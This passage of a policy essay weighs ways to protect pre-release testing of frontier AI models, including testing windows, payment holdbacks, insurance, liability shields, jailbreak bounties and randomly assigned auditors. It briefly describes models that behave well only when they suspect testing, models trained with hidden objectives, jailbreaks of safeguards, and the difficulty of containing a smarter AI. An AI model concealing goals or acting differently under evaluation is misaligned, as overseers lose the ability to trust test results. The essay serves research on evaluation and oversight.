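A minimum testing period is of little use if engineers can change the model on the last day. Under the EU's code, a developer that makes a material change to a model already on sale must complete a full risk assessment before customers get the new version, though it can reuse earlier work that still applies. The FDA can similarly extend a review by three months when information arrives late.

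SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. Ignoring public holidays, a testing window of 20 business days would have ended on 20 November, three days after the launch. Restarting the window for the updated configurations of 6 November would have extended it to 3 December.

A safety fix would have caused that delay, which is a drawback of any full restart. A developer that must wait four more weeks whenever it repairs a fault has a reason to leave small faults alone, or to ask testers not to look for more. A rule could instead require retesting whatever the repair affects, followed by a shorter fixed period, perhaps five business days, for testers to look for side effects. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which changes were small enough for this shorter process, because a small edit to a model's training can alter its behaviour in unexpected places.

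### Spreading out decisions and checking rushed ones

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Cohen, Gurun and Li propose two remedies for the year-end rush of drug approvals. One is to require regulators to spread approvals more evenly over the year. In their data, an even spread would move about 10% of approvals out of December. They found that the December rush is especially large when the year starts slowly, so a monthly target might help, though it could also replace the December rush with a smaller one every month.

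The other remedy is a "holding tank", in which the regulator would review some of the drugs approved in a busy period a second time before giving them final permission. The regulator would set the length of the wait, which would end with the second review. It could also choose some drugs for a second review at random throughout the year, to stop officials from approving more drugs just before the busy period began.

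Both ideas could apply to AI evaluators, who sometimes receive several companies' models in the same week. If each developer had to book a testing period with AISI or CAISI in advance, the institute could spread out the work, but a developer might book early and then deliver an unfinished model to keep its place. A second review after release would suit a model that a company can withdraw or restrict, but for an open-weight model it would have to come before release. Under the EU's code, developers are already expected to give independent evaluators free access after release, and normally can't block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

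### Agreements between rivals

Developers could also agree with each other to test for longer, which would remove the fear that a rival will use the time to get ahead. The vaccine makers' 2020 pledge worked roughly this way. The EU's code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and equipment, and Anthropic has asked for a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

Competition law limits what rivals may agree to do. An agreement to delay products can harm customers, and a good motive doesn't necessarily make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding by an association of engineers, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

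The carmakers' agreement discouraged companies from exceeding a standard, whereas a minimum testing period would let every developer test for longer. A minimum period is therefore easier to defend, though it would still delay some products. Companies would face more legal risk if they told each other their planned release dates. They could reduce the risk by letting an independent body write the standard and deciding separately whether to follow it. American companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Setting the period by law would avoid most of the legal risk, because companies would have nothing to agree on.

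### Testing during training

All these rules focus on release, but a model can do harm earlier, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. That is why Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo wants testing to begin during training. A longer wait before launch would not stop an AI agent from misbehaving while the company's own staff use it.

The EU's code partly deals with this by asking developers to run lighter tests throughout development, at points they choose. These tests don't have to meet the standards that include the 20-business-day example. METR's template suggests testing each time the effective computing power used to train the model doubles and after each phase of post-training. It also suggests testing before giving more teams access, giving the model new tools or using it to run important internal operations. California's law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their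 assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Testing at each doubling leaves long gaps between tests late in training. If a run lasts 12 weeks at a steady pace, tests might fall at the end of weeks 3, 6 and 12. The model would then go untested for the last six weeks, when it is most capable. A developer could add a test every two weeks, which would take some staff and computing time. A developer could also evade the rule by defining "important internal operations" so narrowly that everyday use never qualifies.

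Tests during training can't replace tests just before release, because the safeguards against misuse by criminals and careless customers aren't ready until late. These people can misuse a model only once they have access to it. But a model can act against its instructions as soon as someone runs it, so tests for that have to begin during training, in a secure environment. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that "it's hard to make a box" that holds something much smarter than its makers.

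### What waiting costs users

Every extra week of testing also keeps a model from people who would benefit from it. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that companies which depend on frontier models might have to wait for new capabilities while the government reviews them. A hospital or software company may have planned its work around a model's expected release.

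Delays would not accumulate under a rule that applied to every release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If testing added four weeks to each model, users would still get a new version every 75 days, but for 28 of those days they would be using the older one when they could have had its successor. Missing the newer version's improvements for those four weeks could be trivial for someone writing letters but serious for a researcher working on an urgent disease.

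Delaying a release is also a safety problem for people who defend computer networks, because attackers may already have a model that is nearly as good. The executive order gives trusted partners early access, which lets some defenders repair flaws while testing continues. But the Federation of American Scientists points out that the order has no established criteria for choosing those partners. A small hospital that isn't chosen has to wait, even if its systems are among the easiest to attack.

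## Payments and prizes that reward verified safety

Rules can force a developer to wait, but a funder can also reduce how much money the developer loses by waiting. In the earlier example, a developer had time for two weeks of testing instead of six and would lose $100 million by missing its date. Suppose the investor pays only $60 million for meeting the date and holds back the other $40 million until an independent verifier confirms that the developer has completed six weeks of testing, even if this happens after the date.

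### What a holdback changes

A developer that releases on time after two weeks of testing now gets $60 million. One that waits four more weeks loses the $60 million but earns the $40 million, so waiting costs it $20 million instead of $100 million. The extra testing still lowers the chance of releasing an undetected serious fault by about 3.8 percentage points. Waiting therefore pays if such a fault would cost the developer more than about $530 million, down from $2.6 billion.

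This can reverse the decision. In the earlier example, where a fault would cost the developer $1 billion, four more weeks of testing reduced its expected losses by about $38 million. That saving was too small to justify giving up $100 million, but it would justify giving up $20 million.

| Terms of the $100 million | Paid if on time with two weeks of tests | Paid if four weeks late with six weeks of tests | Loss above which waiting pays |
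|---|---|---|---|
| All for meeting the date | $100 million | Nothing | $2.6 billion |
| $5 million held back | $95 million | $5 million | $2.4 billion |
| $40 million held back | $60 million | $40 million | $530 million |
| $50 million held back | $50 million | $50 million | Any loss |
| $40 million held back, but payable for tests finished after release | $100 million | $40 million | $1.6 billion |

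The result depends most on the assumption that a rushed release cannot earn the holdback. If the developer could release on time and finish the tests afterwards, it would collect the whole $100 million, as the last row shows. The contract must therefore require the six weeks to end before release. The calculation also keeps the earlier example's assumptions about faults and testing, and assumes that the developer can afford to wait for its money.

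Construction clients have long used holdbacks, commonly keeping about 5% of the price until the builder fixes any defects. A holdback that small would hardly affect the developer's decision. A large one costs the investor money, because it now pays $40 million for a late system that would previously have earned the developer nothing. The developer also has less reason to finish building on time, although it still loses $60 million if it is late.

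The investor should pay for competent testing whatever the testers find. If the holdback depended on a clean result, the developer would want testers who were unlikely to find problems. But if it depended only on setting aside six weeks, the developer could be paid even if no one did any testing in that time. The verifier therefore also has to check who did the testing, which version they tested and how much access they had. Without that check, the developer would still neglect whatever the investor can't measure, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

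### Milestones and self-reported progress

An investor that pays by milestones often has to rely on the developer's own reports of progress. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite a survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false reports, most often in estimates and status updates. They work out what contract a funder should offer when it can't check progress itself.

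The project needs two breakthroughs. The funder can see the second, which completes the project, but only the developer knows when it has made the first. The developer can also secretly divert money to its own benefit, which slows the work. With a single final deadline, a developer that still lacks the first breakthrough will eventually see that it has little chance of finishing and will stop trying. If the funder threatens to cancel the project earlier unless the developer reports progress, the developer will report progress whether or not it has made any.

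Green and Taylor's solution is a soft deadline. On that date the funder asks whether the developer has made the first breakthrough. If the developer says yes, it gets a short, fixed period to finish. If it says no, the project goes on probation, and the funder may cancel it at any moment with a constant probability. A developer that reports a breakthrough during probation gets the same fixed period to finish.

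Suppose the fixed period is ten weeks. The formula then sets the chance of cancellation at about 10% a week, so that without a breakthrough, probation would last ten weeks on average. A developer with no breakthrough gains nothing by lying and diverting money for ten weeks, because it can expect the same amount of funding if it tells the truth. A developer that has made the breakthrough prefers ten guaranteed weeks, because it has only one step left and doesn't want to risk cancellation.

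In this contract, a delay in the first stage does not shorten the second. If building is the first stage and testing the second, testers get six weeks whether building ends in week 20 or 24. The model includes no safety risk, so it supports letting the date slip even when the funder cares only about finishing the project at a reasonable cost.

Green and Taylor also find that the funder gains by making progress reports slightly burdensome, for instance by requiring paperwork. A developer who falsely claims progress always bears that burden, while some developers with real progress finish before the soft deadline and never have to report. The funder also does better if the first stage is somewhat, but not much, harder than the second.

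Green and Taylor think some funders come close to cancelling projects at random, although none do so openly. They note that American research agencies are vague about what happens when a progress report is late. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues study projects that suffer setbacks, as an AI project does when a model fails a safety test just before release. They find that the best contract responds to a late setback by choosing at random between cancellation and an extension. A sponsor that cannot commit to a random choice gives the contractor more time.

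These models are hard to apply to safety mainly because the funder must be able to recognise a finished project. The funder can see that an AI model is on sale, but not whether it was tested well. A soft deadline may get the developer to report honestly on building the model, but the funder still needs a verifier for the tests.

### Contests and purchases with a safety threshold

When a contest adds points for safety to points for performance, a team can make up for poor safety with good performance. In South Korea's contest, safety was worth about 2 points out of 100. Organisers can prevent this trade-off by excluding every entry that fails a safety test before ranking the rest.

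DARPA made safe driving a condition of entering the final of its 2007 Urban Challenge, in which driverless cars drove through mock city streets among other traffic. Thirty-five teams came to the qualifying trials. DARPA had planned to admit up to 20 to the final but admitted only 11, because the other cars had not driven safely enough. Six finished the course. The cars from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed, without hurting anyone, so the threshold did not exclude every car that could make a dangerous mistake. DARPA's staff could also stop any car by remote control, a precaution that a developer loses once people have downloaded its model.

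A safety threshold gives a team no reason to exceed the minimum and leaves the deadline in place, but it does stop a team from winning by skipping the test. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge reduced scores for wrong answers, but teams could still gamble on a doubtful repair.

A buyer can remove the race to finish first by promising to pay anyone who meets a standard. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. A manufacturer could earn the money only with a vaccine that met a published specification and passed the World Health Organization's quality review. GSK and Pfizer signed supply agreements in 2010. The Serum Institute of India's vaccine passed the review almost ten years later, and the company still received a share.

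The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, who helped design the scheme, reported in 2020 that more than 150 million children had received these vaccines. There was no comparison group. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were also in late-stage development before the commitment began, so their success is little evidence of whether such a commitment would lead a company to develop something new.

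A health service could make a similar promise to buy an AI system that reads X-rays, because it can specify in advance which errors matter and test for them on images the developer has never seen. Such a promise would be much harder to make for a general-purpose model, because the buyer would have to list the dangerous things the model might do, and the list could be out of date by the time a developer met its requirements.

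Buyers can also require an independent assessment of existing products. Under the US government's FedRAMP programme, a company that wants to sell cloud services to federal agencies has traditionally needed an accredited outside assessor to test their security. The Government Accountability Office found in 2019 that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use the programme, and one was using 90 cloud services that had not gone through it. Developers gain little from meeting a requirement that buyers ignore when they are in a hurry. The company also usually chooses and pays its assessor, which creates a conflict of interest.

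### Legal protection for certified developers

A legislature can reward testing without spending money by protecting certified developers from lawsuits. California considered this in SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, victims could have won damages only for intentional misconduct.

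In the running example, this protection would add little to the developer's reasons to test, because the testing needed for certification would already remove most of the risk that the law protects against. Suppose that half of the developer's $1 billion loss from a serious fault would come from lawsuits and half from lost customers, and that certification requires six weeks of testing. After six weeks, the chance of releasing the fault is down to about 1.4%, so protection from $500 million of lawsuits is worth only about $7 million. Protection would be worth more to a developer that expected many groundless lawsuits.

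Once certified, the developer would also have less reason to look for new faults. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned of a "check-the-box" approach to safety. In its example, a company buys certified software for self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and uses the vehicles anyway. If one of the vehicles killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the software's developer liable.

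The analysis also predicted a race to the bottom among the certifiers, because they could compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier. Certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the worst penalty a bad certifier could have faced was losing its designation. The bill's supporters, including academics and AI policy experts, argued that independent experts could update standards much faster than a legislature.

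In April 2025, McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but an injured person could have produced evidence to the contrary. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that he later removed this presumption, apparently in January 2026, when he replaced the attorney general's role with a new state commission. Later amendments dropped the commission.

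The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 does not protect developers from liability. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, a developer's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An audit may therefore help a careful developer in court, but the developer can't know in advance how much.

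The law lets verifiers charge market rates to the companies they assess, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but it doesn't stop a developer from giving its next contract to a more lenient verifier. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed a law creating a state register of AI auditors.

The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) order a study of such verifiers. A draft bill in Congress would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Under the bill, a federal centre could suspend a verifier or revoke its licence.

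### Insurance priced on audits

An insurer has a reason to care about audit quality, because it pays if the audit misses something. It can charge less to a developer that tests well. If an insurer covered the whole $1 billion loss in the example, its expected cost would be about $51 million after two weeks of testing and $14 million after six. If the premium reflected that difference, the developer would save about $38 million by testing for the extra four weeks.

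This is no more than the developer would save in expected losses without insurance. But managers may underestimate those losses. If they put the chance of a serious fault at 1% and the insurer puts it at 10%, they would expect longer testing to save only about $4 million without insurance, whereas the lower premium would save them $38 million for certain. Insurance can correct overconfidence if the insurer's estimate is better than the managers'.

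The best evidence that such pricing works comes from petrol stations. Michigan used to pay for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks through a state fund that charged all owners the same. When the fund closed to new claims in the 1990s, owners had to buy private insurance, and insurers charged more for old or badly protected tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2011 that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%. Caskey and Ozel similarly found that workplace injuries linked to earnings targets rose less where claims had a larger effect on premiums.

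Fuel tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are dangerous, but insurers of frontier models have no comparable record of claims, and the model they insure may be only a few months old. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, is trying to make up for the missing record by combining insurance for AI agents with its own safety standard and audits. This approach is more promising for common failures, such as an agent giving customers wrong information, than for catastrophes, because an insurer that a catastrophe would bankrupt has little reason to charge for damage beyond what it could pay.

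### Rewards for reported flaws

Many software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and AI developers have extended the practice to jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early version of its classifiers. It reported in February 2025 that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying without success. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built another and invited the public to attack it. Within a week, four people had got past all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

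The first result was reassuring only about the first version of the system. The second programme also attracted more people, which may explain part of the difference in results. Both programmes cost far less than a team of full-time experts would have, and the public attack revealed weaknesses that Anthropic could fix before relying on the system.

Rewards for finding flaws attract fewer people as flaws become harder to find. If an expert has a 5% chance of finding a $15,000 flaw in 100 hours, the work pays $7.50 an hour on average. Good testers will find other work, and the lack of reports may then look like evidence of safety. A funder can avoid this by paying for a documented search and adding a bonus for any flaw found. OpenAI already offers its outside assessors payment for the search.

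The developer usually writes the rules of a reward programme and can decide that an embarrassing result doesn't qualify. It may also control what the public hears. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards but required entrants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable while a dangerous method still works, but after the fix it mainly protects the company's reputation. A developer can also run such a programme after release, so rewards don't protect the time for pre-release testing unless an investor makes a completed programme a condition of payment.

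### An experiment with pollution auditors

Most of these schemes depend on a verifier to report bad news about a company it would like to work for again. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how badly such reporting can fail and tested a remedy. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

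Since 1996, Gujarat had required many factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently hadn't taken all the measurements they reported. On paper, the regulator could ban a dishonest auditor, and no auditor could work for the same factory more than three years in a row.

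The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
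- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers repeat the readings at some factories under the old system, where the auditors didn't expect it. For soot and other particles in the air, auditors had reported 93% of those factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

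The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories. Accurate reports put those factories at the greatest risk of punishment, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

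Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, auditors still put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, while 14% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the accuracy bonus itself helped. They think the parts depend on each other. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat readings.

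These numbers give a rough idea of what good verification is worth to an investor. Under the old system, auditors reported about two-thirds of the readings that were over the limit as being under it. Under the new system, they misreported about one in seven. If verifiers of AI testing wrongly approved rushed releases at the same rates, a developer that rushed would have some chance of collecting the $40 million holdback. With the old kind of auditor, waiting would pay only if a fault would cost the developer at least about $1.2 billion. With the new kind, the threshold would be about $680 million, fairly close to the $530 million for a verifier that never wrongly approves a rushed release.

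Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. The reform included random assignment, a set fee and repeat checks. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the new rules as part of what the researchers had tested, so their effects may differ from those in the experiment.

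### Applying the remedy to AI

A government or a group of investors could assign AI evaluators at random and pay them from a common fund. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed something close to the common fund. It asked the government to pay evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Under its proposal, evaluators would also be largely free to publish their criticisms, except for confidential information.

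Random assignment needs enough competent verifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks. Industry groups told California legislators that the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". If only three evaluators were qualified, a developer would still know who might be assigned, and that evaluator might already be testing a rival's model. Random assignment would still address one of the main problems in Gujarat by preventing developers from dismissing an evaluator for being too strict.

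Repeat checks are easier for AI models than for factory smoke, which changes from day to day, because a developer can store the exact version of a model that the first evaluator tested. But red teaming is harder to check than a pollution reading, which is a standard measurement, because it depends partly on ingenuity. If a second team finds a jailbreak that the first one missed, the first may have been careless or merely unlucky. A fund would need to compare evaluators over many models before it cut anyone's pay for inaccuracy, and the best evaluators might refuse work on those terms.

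The regulator in Gujarat could also punish a factory when an accurate audit revealed a violation. An accurate evaluation of an AI model may have less effect if nobody can act on it. A holdback gives the investor a limited power to act, because the investor can refuse to pay if the tests are inadequate.

### Tests that developers can't prepare for

An honest verifier can still be wrong if the developer has trained its model to pass. Contestants in South Korea's national model programme faced such accusations over benchmarks. The simplest remedy is to use tests the developer has never seen. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record the questions, so the verifier would need either new questions for each model or a way to run the model where the developer can't see the questions.

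Unseen questions are less useful against a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested. *Position* (2026) rates tests of behaviour as weak evidence about hidden objectives, and tools that examine a model's internal activity as much better. It argues that pressure to release quickly, competition between countries and the convenience of simple checks encourage people to settle for the weaker evidence. A payment scheme could make this worse, because investors will find it easiest to base a contract on a test with a clear score.

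Investors can check a verifier's skill by planting a known fault, as DARPA did with the programs in its AI Cyber Challenge. In an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could use the model only as a customer would, failed.

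Testing verifiers on a planted fault makes it possible to pay them for a credible negative finding. If a verifier has just found a hidden objective planted in a copy of the model, its report that the real model has none deserves more trust and more money. The verifier could still miss real faults, since planted faults may be easier to detect than accidental ones, but the test would identify verifiers that had hardly looked.

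A developer can also hire several verifiers and show investors only the best report. If a faulty model has a 50% chance of passing each of three independent assessments, it has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one. Investors can prevent this by paying only for assessments that the developer registered in advance and by receiving every result directly from the verifiers.

Medical research had a similar problem with unpublished trials and shifting definitions of success. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of treatments for heart disease before and after researchers had to register their plans. Of the earlier trials, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 later ones. Other changes in research over those years may explain part of the drop, but the results suggest that researchers who can choose which outcome to emphasise will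 often find a favourable one.

### Developers that can't wait for payment

Holdbacks are hardest on small companies that are short of cash, because they can least afford to wait for payment. Without help, such a company might release on time and forgo the holdback, while a richer competitor delays its release and collects the money. Payments meant to reward safety would then go mostly to companies with more cash.

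The investor can reduce this problem by paying the verifier directly and paying out part of the holdback each week during testing. A bank might also lend against the holdback, and would be more willing to if payment depended on completing the tests, which the developer largely controls, than if it depended on a clean result. With weekly payments, however, a developer could take the first few and then release early. The contract would have to require repayment, which is hard to enforce against a developer that has already spent the money.

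The developer also needs to know that the money will be there. In the British construction industry, builders lost an estimated £700 million of held-back payments over three years because the firms that owed them went bankrupt, according to research for the government in 2017. An investor can avoid this by placing the $40 million with an escrow agent when it signs the contract, and the agent must release it once the verifier confirms the testing. This costs the investor more because it can't use the money in the meantime, but a developer that doubts it will be paid the holdback has no reason to wait for it.
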